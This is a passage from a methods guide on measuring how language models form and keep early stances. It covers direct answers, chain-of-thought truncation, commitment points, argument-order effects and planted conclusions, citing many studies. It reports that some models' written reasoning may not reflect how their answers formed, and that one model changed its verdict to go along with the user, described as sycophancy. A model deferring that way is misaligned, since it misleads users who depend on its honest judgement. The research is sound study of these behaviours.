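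It is worth recording the model's answer before it sees the evidence, after it sees the evidence but before it reasons, and after it reasons, because omitting one can hide what changed the answer. Suppose a model that has seen only the congestion-charge question estimates a 70% chance that the charge works. When it is given ten studies and made to answer immediately, its estimate falls to 40%, and it stays there after written reasoning. The studies therefore changed the answer before the model wrote any reasoning. A researcher who recorded only the last two answers might conclude that the evidence had no effect. With only the first and last, the researcher might attribute the change to the reasoning.

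### Four ways to get an early answer

The simplest method is to tell the model to answer without reasoning. A single reply may differ from the model's most common answer, so the researcher should repeat the request. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 64 direct answers to each question, using several templates that closed the model's reasoning section almost immediately. DeepSeek-R1's most common direct answer was right on 56% of a set of letter-counting questions and 3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics contest. After reasoning, the model got 99% and 77% right, respectively.

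A direct answer may be a guess that the model soon abandons, but it can still affect the reasoning. Across three models and three sets of questions, responses were 21% to 43% longer in the half of cases where the direct answers differed more from the final answer. Dang and colleagues think the model keeps rechecking correct work because it conflicts with the first guess. When they deleted the question from the prompt as soon as a smaller model had reached an answer, the reasoning after that point shrank by 31% to 53%, and accuracy held roughly steady or improved. Deleting the question also removes the text the model would need to check its work, which could explain the shorter reasoning. Still, these models clearly were not just justifying their first guesses.

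The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers show the strength of its stance as well as its direction. On a multiple-choice question, the researcher stops the model where the answer should begin and reads the probability of each option. This requires access to the probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide. The result also depends on how the answers are worded. Suppose one answer is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and another is two tokens with a probability of 0.4 each. The longer answer has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the shorter one ranks higher. If the researcher averages over tokens to avoid penalising length, the longer one ranks higher, by 0.4 to 0.2.

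The probabilities may also overstate the model's confidence. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, gave its answers about the latitudes of cities with how often those answers were right. They got the closest match by dividing the log-odds by 3.3, which turns a raw 98% into 76%.

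Open questions have no list of options, so the researcher may have to ask for a first hypothesis: "Before you read the studies, what is your best guess, and how sure are you from 0 to 100?" Asking may create a view the model did not have, so the prompt should allow "no view" as an answer. The stated confidence may not match the model's probabilities, and someone has to decide whether two differently worded hypotheses are the same. Wan and colleagues suggest having several models generate candidate answers and then treating the question as multiple choice, though they expect the generated answers to add noise and bias.

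The last method is to interrupt the model's chain of thought. Lanham, Chen and colleagues established this procedure in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question and had the model answer with none of the chain, then with only its first sentence, then with its first two, and so on. They counted how often these answers matched the answer from the complete chain. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

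Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only task where the model's answers depended more on the reasoning. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the reasoning had almost no effect.

### When a "direct" answer contains hidden working

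A model may still reason when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 36 models on mathematics and logic in three ways. They asked for step-by-step reasoning, asked for only the final answer, or forced an answer by writing the start of it into the model's reply and stopping the model within 16 tokens.

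On grade-school mathematics, 43% of the requested answers from 29 open models were longer than 16 tokens, and a third still were when the prompt added "Do not show any working under any circumstances." A judge model found at least one step of reasoning in 63% of these long answers, but in no more than 1% of the short ones.

The most accurate of the 36 models was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition mathematics problems, chain of thought raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points compared with asking it to answer directly, and by 16.0 points compared with forcing it to. When asked for a direct answer, it gave a long one 79% of the time, so these "direct" answers already had most of the benefit of reasoning.

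If a model's supposedly early answer already includes some reasoning, it will agree with the final answer more often, making the model look more decided than it is. This error is worst on harder questions, where it matters most, because models were more likely to write long answers to them. Ariel and colleagues examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 had done nothing to stop the model from reasoning in its direct answer.

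Forced answers have problems too. One model, asked to divide 10 by 2/3, filled the answer box with "10 × 3/2", which is the right calculation but not an answer. Starting a model's reply for it can also change how it responds, and some services don't allow it. The current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Researchers who can only request an answer can still count the tokens in each reply and analyse the long ones separately. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, since many long replies just restate the question, and it doesn't help when the answers themselves are long, as with the names in one of the study's benchmarks.

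### Do strong early stances survive reasoning?

Wan and colleagues tested whether stronger early stances go with more one-sided reasoning. They used three small open models, Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, and five sets of questions about common sense, social situations, everyday physics, general knowledge and algebra.

They measured the strength of the early stance by the entropy of the direct-answer probabilities, which shows how evenly those probabilities are spread. With *n* options, the formula is

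entropy = −(1 / log *n*) × Σ *P*(option) × log *P*(option)

The result is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and 1 when it divides the probability equally among the options, so low entropy means a strong stance. With two options, a 95% to 5% split has an entropy of 0.29, and a 60% to 40% split has one of 0.97.

Four larger models read each rationale and voted on which answer it supported, so that the writing and the answering could be studied separately. The problem arose in the writing if the rationale supports the wrong option, and in the answering if the rationale supports the right option but the model being tested then picks another.

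Models that started with a strong stance usually kept their answer, whether it was right or wrong. Answers that began with a weak stance changed more. The most detailed results are for Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA. When its early stance was strong, its rationales were shorter and more likely to support the option it had first favoured. They mostly explained that option and gave fewer reasons against the alternatives. The quality of the rationale also affected the final answer less than when the stance was weak.

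In a further test, Wan and colleagues had one model answer questions from another model's rationale. They picked questions on which the rationale supported a different option from the answering model's own direct answer. On CommonsenseQA, OLMo2 followed Mistral's rationale 78% of the time when OLMo2's own stance was weak and 50% when it was strong. Mistral followed OLMo2's rationale 83% of the time when Mistral's stance was weak and 51% when it was strong.

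Wan and colleagues call this strong evidence of confirmation bias, but the ease of some questions would explain it about as well. If a question is easy for a model, such as where people keep milk, the model's direct answer will be confident and its explanation will be short, with little discussion of places other than the refrigerator.

Confident wrong answers look worse, but they can persist because the model lacks the knowledge to correct them. A rationale the model writes from memory also adds no new evidence, so a confident model has little reason to change its answer. The exchange between models avoids that objection, but the model reading the other's rationale may have been right to reject it, since the rationale only had to contain enough to support an answer, not to be correct.

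The method also makes the relationship look more consistent than it is. Wan and colleagues sorted the questions into many small groups by entropy and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the variation between questions. The correlation between averages can be strong even if the tendency on any one question is weak.

They also predicted that, if models recall facts selectively, supplying the facts would make reasoning more useful. The results were mixed. On the general-knowledge questions, supplying the facts increased the gain from reasoning from 3.5 to 7.4 points for Mistral and from 2.6 to 5.7 for Llama, but reduced it from 3.5 to 2.6 for OLMo2. To show that the stance itself causes the one-sided reasoning, an experiment would have to change the stance while keeping the question and evidence the same.

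### Finding the commitment point

Cutting the chain of thought at every step shows when the answer settles, but researchers define "settles" in different ways. Suppose a model writes six sentences about the congestion charge and finally answers "works". The researcher cuts the text after each sentence and gets these results:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
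| Probability of "works" | 40% | 55% | 45% | 60% | 92% | 90% | 95% |
| Forced answer | failed | works | failed | works | works | works | works |

The answer changes for the last time at sentence 3, so that is the commitment point by the definition Datta and colleagues used for their results. *Drop the Act* (2026) instead uses the first cut at which the forced answer is correct. If the charge does work, this puts the commitment point at sentence 1, even though the answer changes twice more. This definition will tend to place commitment too early, because a model guessing among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

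In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) look for the sentence that raises the model's confidence the most, which here is sentence 4. They tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science. Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. In one model's solutions to competition mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the size of the next largest. The position of the largest jump depended heavily on the model. It often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning for Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

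To check that the text after the jump mattered less, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they kept only the text up to the jump and changed 20% of its numbers, the model still gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the whole solution and changed 20% of the numbers after the jump, it did so 95% of the time. Changing half of the numbers instead lowered these rates to 27% and 72%.

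Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the jump has little or no influence. That seems a bit strong, since altering half its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The comparison is also uneven, because the model could still read the intact early part when the later part was wrong. A safer conclusion is that the model usually didn't need the later text.

Their positions also do not measure how often models decide before they reason. The researchers dropped every question the model answered correctly without reasoning, and every question where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 percentage points. This suits a study of how an answer forms, but it removes many of the cases in which the model had an answer from the start.

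Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, give a more exact definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token, they add up the probability of every agreed wording of "yes" and do the same for "no". The difference between the logarithms of the two totals is

δ = log *P*(yes) − log *P*(no)

A positive δ favours "yes". The model counts as committed from the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (88% confidence), provided δ does not change sign after that and before the answer appears. The lead is the number of tokens between that point and the first token at which a reader could tell what the answer is.

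In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B had to say whether the sum of four numbers was even, or which of two sums was larger, and give its verdict on the last of several lines. The verdict appeared after about 37 to 54 tokens, and the measure indicated the answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens earlier. It matched the answer the model was going to give, whether or not that answer was correct, and in eight cases the model committed early to a wrong one.

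Zhang and colleagues do not treat this as a measurement of belief, because δ depends on which wordings the researcher chooses to count. A positive lead also does not show that the written reasoning is a sham. If a model has just written out the sum of the four numbers, it should favour the right verdict before it reaches the word "yes". They also point out that at temperature zero, a model that continues from the middle of its own text will reproduce the rest of it, so getting the same answer again is no evidence that the model had committed to it by that point in the text.

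Forced answers can also be misleading once the reasoning has mentioned an answer, because the model may copy it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems but changed the last line to state a wrong answer. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the wrong answer on 59% of the problems, compared with 1% for the 32-billion-parameter version. When the wrong answer came before the question, the 7B model repeated it only 2% of the time. A researcher who cuts a chain of thought just after "so the answer is probably B" may therefore be measuring the model's tendency to copy that answer, especially if the model is small.

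### Why difficulty matters

Garcia also stopped models while they were solving such problems themselves, and found almost no early answers. Qwen 2.5-3B got 1.5% of 200 problems right from the question alone, 2% after one step of reasoning, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% after the full solution. It had the answer after the first step in only 3.5% of the problems it eventually solved, and the 7B version did in 4.1%. These models appear to have worked out their answers as they wrote.

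The difficulty of the question for the model largely explains why this seems to conflict with the evidence that models settle early. A model that can recall the answer has it before writing anything, so the reasoning adds little. When a question takes several steps of arithmetic that the model cannot do all at once, it has no answer to commit to until it has written some of them down.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this with two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They compared forced answers with the guesses of another model, which read the reasoning so far and identified which answer, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, where many questions test recall, forced answers matched the final answer well from the beginning, long before the model reading the reasoning could find an answer in it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science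 questions, forced answers started close to chance and improved gradually.

They measured the mismatch as the difference in how fast the forced answers and the reader's guesses improved, so 0 means that both improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the difference between the two benchmarks was much smaller, with mismatches of 0.334 and 0.185.

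Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, reached a similar conclusion by inserting an error into one step of a correct solution and making the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning tasks. Its normal accuracy on these tasks was 87%, 75% and 58%. The kind of error inserted affected how often the model ended with a wrong answer far less than the task did.

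The first of those figures comes from the same benchmark that Garcia used and appears to contradict Garcia's result. Gemma hardly depended on its written steps, while Qwen could not answer without them. However, both the models and the tests were different. Gemma could keep writing after the error and redo the calculation, whereas Qwen had to answer immediately. A model can recover from a bad step without having known the answer beforehand, so resistance to errors is not a good measure of early commitment.

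Difficulty does not fully explain when a model commits to an answer. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the commitment point more than the task did, although they dropped questions that models could answer without reasoning, which may have hidden part of the effect of difficulty. Nearly all of this work also uses questions with a known correct answer. Whether a congestion charge has worked is partly a matter of judgement, and a model could have a firm view on it even though nothing it could recall or calculate would settle the question. Early commitment would be more worrying there than on a school science question, but these experiments do not show how common it is.

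### Recording a stance can create one

If a researcher asks a model for a first answer and then continues the same conversation, the model can see that answer. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether seeing it affects the model's second answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then gave it a chance to change its answer. Half of the conditions showed the model its first answer, and the other half replaced that answer with "xx". The second prompt could also include advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%.

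Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer and 13.1% when it could. In the cleanest comparison, Gemma received no advice and so had learned nothing new. Its confidence in its first answer was almost exactly what it should have been when that answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it was visible. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two older OpenAI models, also kept their first answers more often when they could see them.

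Some of the difference in how often Gemma changed its answer must come from chance, because at a temperature of 1, a model that cannot see its first answer will sometimes draw a different one. Chance is a harder explanation for the rise in confidence, because Kumaran and colleagues measured it from the probabilities. They also tested whether the model was just copying, by replacing its answer with the wrong one on a question about which of two numbers was even. The model rejected the wrong answer about 75% of the time.

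The result depended heavily on who gave the answer. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden, and the difference was not significant. In psychology, choice-supportive bias is the tendency to favour an option because one has chosen it.

This is narrower than confirmation bias, because Gemma did not give extra weight to advice that agreed with it. When its answer was hidden, Gemma changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify if the advice disagreed, and by roughly the right amount if it agreed. When the answer was visible, Gemma still changed its confidence twice as much as it should have in response to disagreement, even after allowing for the boost from seeing the answer. A model can therefore favor its own answer and still give too much weight to advice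 that contradicts it. Advice from another model differs from other kinds of evidence, though, because part of the response to it may be deference.

The remedy is to record the early stance in a separate conversation. The researcher asks for an immediate answer in one conversation, then presents the question and the evidence in a new one that doesn't include that answer. To record the stance after the third of ten documents, the researcher can copy the conversation at that point, ask for an answer in the copy, and continue the original without asking. Likewise, a researcher who cuts a chain of thought short to demand an answer should do so only in a copy.

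The two conversations are sampled separately, so the recorded answer may differ from the one the model would have given in the main run. Repeating the request gives an estimate of how often the model starts on each side, which is usually what the researcher needs to know. But in everyday use, people often get an answer first and then add evidence in the same chat. The researcher can study this by running the second stage with and without the first answer in the context. The difference between the results is the effect of having already answered.

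## Swapping the order of arguments and evidence

If a model bases its early stance on the first argument it reads, reordering the same arguments may change its judgement. A change caused by the order alone is called an order effect, which can favour what comes first (primacy) or what comes last (recency).

The psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated the primacy effect in 1946 with lists of adjectives. Some people heard that a person was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious, and others heard the same words in reverse. Those who heard the good qualities first generally formed a better impression. In *On Psychology of AI*, Hämäläinen (2025) tested three models for the same effect, using 200 pairs of job candidates described by the same six adjectives in different orders.

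When GPT-4o had to choose between the two candidates, it picked the one whose good qualities came first 65.5% of the time and the other 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash split evenly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to choose because the candidates were identical. Hämäläinen then had the models rate each candidate separately from 1 to 5. GPT-4o and Claude usually gave both the same score, but when the scores differed, all three models more often gave the higher one to the candidate whose good qualities came last. GPT-4o's primacy effect therefore became a recency effect when it rated the same lists separately.

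### What a change of order should do

Suppose a model reads argument A for the congestion charge and argument B against it. If the order tells the model nothing about the charge, it should end in the same place either way:

log-odds after A then B = log-odds after B then A

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds in Bayes' rule, so multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio becomes adding a number to the log-odds. Under Bayes' rule, two pieces of evidence, A and B, add the same total whichever one the model reads first, because the total depends on how probable A and B are together. This holds even when the evidence overlaps. If two reports describe the same traffic survey, the second should add very little, but the total is still the same in both orders.

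Order often carries information. A rebuttal makes sense only after the argument it answers, a later report may correct an earlier one, and a search engine usually lists results in order of estimated relevance. A researcher can remove most of these signals by choosing arguments that do not refer to each other, deleting dates and telling the model that the order is random.

People often fail to meet this standard, and the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992 explains why the direction of the error varies. In a simple version, when someone updates after every item, an argument against a claim removes a share of their current belief, and an argument for it closes a share of the gap to certainty. Suppose both shares are one half and the person starts at 50%. If the favourable argument comes first, belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If it comes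 last, belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The last argument has more effect because the first moves belief in the opposite direction, leaving more room to move it back. People who judge only at the end of a short and simple series tend to anchor on the first item instead, so the model predicts that the first item will have more influence (primacy). Asking for an opinion along the way can therefore reverse the order effect.

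### Running the comparison

For each dispute, the researcher writes one prompt with the instructions first, the two arguments next and the question last, then makes a second version with only the arguments swapped. Each argument should keep its letter, "A" or "B", when it moves, and the researcher should assign the letters at random across disputes. Otherwise, a preference for the letter A will look like a preference for the first position.

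The researcher then gives each version to the model several times, in separate conversations. *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects* (Tamba, 2026) criticises published measurements that rely on a single shuffle, because they mix the effect of position with sampling noise. Two arguments have only two possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million, so with a long list the researcher has to sample some orders, move one item at a time, or compare putting all the supporting studies first with putting all the opposing studies first.

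A test that changes the position of evidence can easily move other text by accident. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, studied how models respond when an image or recording contradicts the user's written description. They re-examined an earlier protocol that swapped the image with a block of text containing the description, the task instructions and a warning that the text might be wrong. Moving the image to the end in this way made a small Qwen model choose the image's answer 28.6 percentage points less often. When Li and colleagues instead kept the instructions and warning in front of both sources, moving the image to the end made the model choose the image's answer 9.5 points more often on the same 807 examples.

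They also included a good placebo, repeating each swap with text unrelated to the question and subtracting that effect from the effect with contradictory text. After the subtraction, putting the attachment last still raised how often the models chose its answer by 9 to 29 points, across six models each tested on two datasets. The effect also persisted when the models were explicitly told to trust the image if it disagreed with the text.

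Swapping the order alone can measure the effect of order, but it can't show which source the model favors. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* gave Gemma 4 two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", one in an older guideline and the other in a recent update. If "Waterfall" always came from the update, a model biased toward that word would seem to favor recent sources in both orders. The study therefore ran each pair in four versions, so that each word appeared with each source in each position. A pilot without this precaution produced a spurious swing about six times the size of the position effect in the study's cleanest condition.

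### Flips and first-speaker wins

Suppose a researcher runs 100 disputes in both orders. The claimant wins both times in 40 of them, and the defendant wins both times in 30. Whoever speaks first wins both times in 22, and whoever speaks second wins both times in 8.

The verdict changes with the order in 22 + 8 = 30 of the 100 disputes, so the flip rate is 30%. The first speaker wins 114 of the 200 trials, or 57%. Of these wins, 70 come from the 70 disputes with a stable verdict, where the winner speaks first in one trial and second in the other. The other 44 come from the 22 disputes that go to the first speaker both times.

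Other results could have produced either figure alone:

| Disputes won by the first speaker both times | Disputes won by the second speaker both times | Flip rate | First speaker's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 8 | 30% | 57% |
| 15 | 15 | 30% | 50% |
| 14 | 0 | 14% | 57% |

Almost a third of the verdicts from a model with 15 disputes on each side depend on who speaks first, but the model would look unbiased if a researcher reported only the first speaker's share. Reporting only the flip rate would hide the definite lean of the model with 22 and 8.

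In a model that ignores order, chance flips are equally likely to go either way, so they raise the flip rate but leave the first speaker's share near 50%. The flip rate should therefore be compared with the rate of change on reruns in the same order. If 12 of the 100 disputes change on those reruns, reversing the order accounts for only about 18 of the 30 flips. McNemar's test on the 22 flips that favour the first speaker and the 8 that favour the second gives (22 − 8)² / 30 = 6.5, so this lean towards the first speaker is unlikely to be chance.

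The order can change a model's confidence even when the verdict stays the same. For example, the model might give the claimant a 90% chance in one order and 60% in the other. The difference in log-odds measures this effect.

### Court cases that divided the judges

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested both argument orders on real legal disputes. They chose 15 appeal cases, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each case, so none had an uncontroversial right answer. Four models wrote arguments for each party, and 20 models or model settings acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

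The order test reversed the parties and their arguments in the trials that set GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, a much weaker advocate. Order should have mattered less with such a gap in quality, but reversing it still changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. A judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict in 50% of trials. GPT-5 nano chose the first party in 51% of trials, so its share of first-party wins did not reveal the problem. Mistral Small changed its verdict in 35% of trials and clearly favoured the second party, choosing the first in only 35%. Of the 20 set-ups, two significantly favoured the first party and five the second.

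Suttle and Lillis wanted to show that the verdicts changed because of the order of the arguments and not because of general instability. They compared these changes with how often each model gave its most common verdict on a case when it read no arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget did so 92% of the time. The rate at which two runs disagree depends on how the other 8% is distributed. If it is spread evenly over the cases, two runs disagree 2 × 0.92 × 0.08 = 15% of the time. If it all comes from a few cases on which the model is evenly split, they disagree 8% of the time. Gemini's flip rate of 11% lies between these figures, so reversing the order may not have caused any additional changes.

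For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, the same calculation gives 3% to 6%, but reversing the order changed 18% of its verdicts, so order probably mattered. However, verdicts may be less stable when the prompt contains two opposing arguments than when it contains none, and only rerunning the full prompt in its original order would measure that.

The order test also changes how to read their main result. They measured how persuadable each judge was by how far the better advocate's success rate departed from 50%. By this measure, GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning seemed the least persuadable judge, but it switched sides 82% of the time when it read a single argument against its own first decision. Its apparent firmness with two advocates was more likely a failure to tell a good argument from a bad one.

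### How much position matters

With a longer list, a researcher can move one item and leave the rest in place. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, did this with biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a gene more active in a certain type of cancer cell. They put one strong piece of supporting evidence at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and filled the other places with the same neutral results in the same order. They tested 256 hypotheses from each of three fields, asking for the probability that each hypothesis was true.

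They measured the effect in decibans, a logarithmic unit in which 10 decibans multiply the odds by 10 and 1 deciban multiplies them by about 1.26. Without written reasoning, the open model Qwen3 gave the evidence 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first than it did on average in the three later positions. Claude Opus 5 gave it 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no detectable difference. The largest effect, 1.01 decibans, was in a version of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues had trained to output a probability directly. That is enough to move a probability from 50% to 56%. Another trained version gave extra weight to evidence at both ends of the list about equally, so comparing only the first and last positions would have missed the effect.

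The effects on Gemma 4 were larger and less stable. It favoured the first document in all ten conditions in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, but the strength of the preference depended on the wording. Moving a document from second place to first multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.4 in one condition and 5.9 in another. The preference was strongest when the two documents differed only in the word they recommended. This result comes from one small model and 13 pairs of words, but it shows the risk of measuring position bias with one template and quoting the figure as a property of the model.

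The choice of disputes also matters. *Judging the Judges* tested 15 models as judges of other models' answers, in more than 150,000 evaluations. The effect of order varied between judges and tasks, and depended strongly on the difference in quality between the two answers. Order presumably affects the verdict more when the two sides are close, so a researcher can make the same model look consistent or inconsistent by choosing different disputes.

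### Why the first argument has a special role

Most language models process the first argument differently from the second because of causal masking, which lets the network build its internal representation of each token only from that token and the ones before it. When argument A comes before argument B, the representation of B can depend on A, but the representation of A is the same as if B had never appeared. The model can still draw on both when it answers.

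An early stance could affect the reading of later evidence in this way, but the same structure can produce order effects without any stance. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) shows mathematically that causal masking, combined with connections that carry each token's information forward from layer to layer, can give the beginning and end of a text more influence than the middle. *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) describes two other causes. Models tend to attend heavily to the first few tokens, and common position encodings weaken the links between distant tokens, which favours text near the question.

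The balance between these influences can change with text length. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that the advantage of early text shrank as the input filled more of the space the model could read at once, while the advantage of late text stayed about the same. Models also reasoned less accurately about information in the middle, largely because they failed to retrieve it. When they did retrieve it, its position mattered much less. A researcher can check for failed retrieval by asking the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate each argument. If it leaves one out, the order effect may come from failed retrieval rather than from how the model weighs evidence.

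### Does longer reasoning help?

A model writes its reasoning after reading both arguments, so it can reconsider the first in light of the second. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), reasoning models performed more evenly across positions when they answered questions from several documents.

Igoe and colleagues also found that reasoning shifted the models' preference from the first position towards later ones by about half a deciban. In Qwen3, this cut the preference for the first position from 0.69 to 0.20. In a version they had trained to give better probabilities, it turned a preference of 0.18 for the first position into a slightly larger preference of 0.27 for later ones. In these models, whether the shift reduced the bias depended on the model's preference without reasoning.

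Other results are less encouraging. When *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had four small models explain themselves before choosing between options, the estimated position bias grew in all four and switched direction in one. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning models acting as judges favoured the last option, more so on matters of preference than of fact. It suggests that these models have learned from examples in which long reasoning leads to a conclusion, and so treat whatever comes last as more considered. However, a model from the same family without reasoning training behaved similarly. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in four families on 30 items covering several cognitive biases, and found no family in which the reasoning model was less biased.

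Suttle and Lillis allow a more direct comparison because they tested ten pairs of the same or closely related models with more and less reasoning. The version that reasoned more had the higher flip rate in seven pairs and the lower one in two, and one pair tied. Most of the differences were small, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would happen by chance about 18% of the time. But GPT-5 nano changed 58% of its verdicts with minimal reasoning and only 31% with medium reasoning. Reasoning may help a model that is otherwise close to guessing and do little for the rest.

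It is harder to tell how reasoning length affects bias when the model chooses the length itself. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' values affect their numerical estimates, found that longer reasoning was associated with less bias in most models. But most models also reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on what the paper calls the "bad" side of a threshold, which could explain both the extra length and the lower bias. An order test could produce a misleading correlation in the opposite direction. Close disputes probably take more reasoning, and their outcomes are also the ones that order can change, so longer reasoning could be associated with stronger position bias without causing it. To avoid this, a researcher can set the reasoning budget, run every dispute in both orders at each budget, and compare the results within each dispute.

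### Testing whether the first argument weakens the second

An order effect does not by itself show that a model formed a stance and then defended it. Recency, where the later argument has more influence, is the opposite of what defending an early stance would produce. Primacy can appear even when there is no opposing evidence. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, Qwen3 favoured evidence in the first position although all the other items were neutral.

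The swap can also miss a stance that the model held before reading either argument, because it only reveals a stance taken from one of them. For example, a model whose training led it to conclude that congestion charges work may give the same verdict in both orders and have a flip rate of zero.

A stronger test measures how much the second argument shifts the model's stance. The researcher records the stance after the first argument, in a separate copy of the conversation, then checks whether the second argument shifts it less than it does alone or after neutral text of the same length as the first argument.

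For example, a model starts at even odds on the congestion charge. Argument B, read alone, takes it to 1 to 4, or 20%, so B divides the odds by 4. Argument A, read alone, takes it to 4 to 1, or 80%. If A and B concern separate evidence, a sound reasoner who reads A and then B should return to even odds. Suppose the model ends at 7 to 3, or 70%. After A, then, B has divided the odds by only 1.7. Several things could have weakened it:

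| Explanation | Effect of B after neutral text | Effect of B after A | Final odds, A then B | Final odds, B then A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, separate evidence | Divides by 4 | Divides by 4 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| The model defends its early stance | Divides by 4 | Divides by 1.7 | 7 to 3 | 3 to 7 |
| Whatever comes second counts for less | Divides by 1.7 | Divides by 1.7 | 7 to 3 | 3 to 7 |
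| A already answers B's point | Divides by 4 | Divides by 1.7 | 7 to 3 | 7 to 3 |

Putting neutral text before B tests whether B loses strength only because it comes second. Running both orders tests whether A contains a good answer to B, which should help A's side in either position. Real results will usually mix these causes with a defended stance. Still, if a model defends its early stance, B should lose strength after A but not after neutral text, and the final odds should depend on the order. The loss should also be larger in disputes where the first argument moved the model further.

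The comparison has to use odds, because percentages can make a sound reasoner look biased. B divides the odds by 4, which takes a reasoner at 50% down 30 points, to 20%. If a stronger first argument had brought the same reasoner to 95%, or 19 to 1, B would take it down only 12 points, to 83%, even though the effect on the odds would be the same.

Models often combine conflicting evidence badly for reasons unrelated to its order. Igoe and colleagues gave models a supporting result, an equal and opposite result, and then both together. In a consistent reasoner, the two results together would shift the log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. Qwen3 without reasoning missed that sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of nearly 6 in the odds, while GPT-5.6 Sol missed it by only 0.3. The study averaged over both orders to cancel any order effect, so the discrepancy can't show that the models favoured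 whichever result they read first. A researcher who tested only one order could easily mistake this inconsistency for a model defending a conclusion it had already reached.

Suttle and Lillis ran a test close to the stronger one, using the model's own decision in place of a first argument. Each model decided a case from the facts alone, then was given an argument for the other side, either by itself or in a conversation that included its decision. DeepSeek's reasoning model changed sides in 74% of trials when given only the argument, and in 46% when the conversation included its decision. For GPT-5.1 with low reasoning, the figures were 19% and 6%. This fits what Kumaran and colleagues found when Gemma was shown its own first answer.

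Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the larger reasoning budget, did the opposite. It changed sides in 11% of trials when it saw only the argument and in 55% when it could also see its decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, because when the decision was visible, the argument came as the user's reply to the model. A model could tend both to stick to its decision and to go along with the user, and in this design the two tendencies would partly cancel. Presenting both arguments in one message, as the work of two outside parties, would remove most of the pressure to agree with the user.

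## Planting a conclusion or reversing the evidence

To look for a stance that a model held before it read any arguments, researchers can suggest a conclusion while keeping the evidence the same. They can also withdraw or reverse the evidence while keeping the prompt the same. Reordering the arguments cannot reveal such a stance.

In the congestion-charge case, the researcher might give a model the same ten studies with and without a sentence saying that an expert thinks the charge has failed. Changing the evidence would mean keeping the question and altering the figures in the studies, so that traffic rose where it had fallen. Either experiment can mislead on its own. A model that ignores the expert may be following the studies, or it may have an answer that nothing in the prompt would change. Running both separates these cases:

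| Does the answer move with the suggestion? | Does it move with the evidence? | What this usually means |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The evidence determines the answer |
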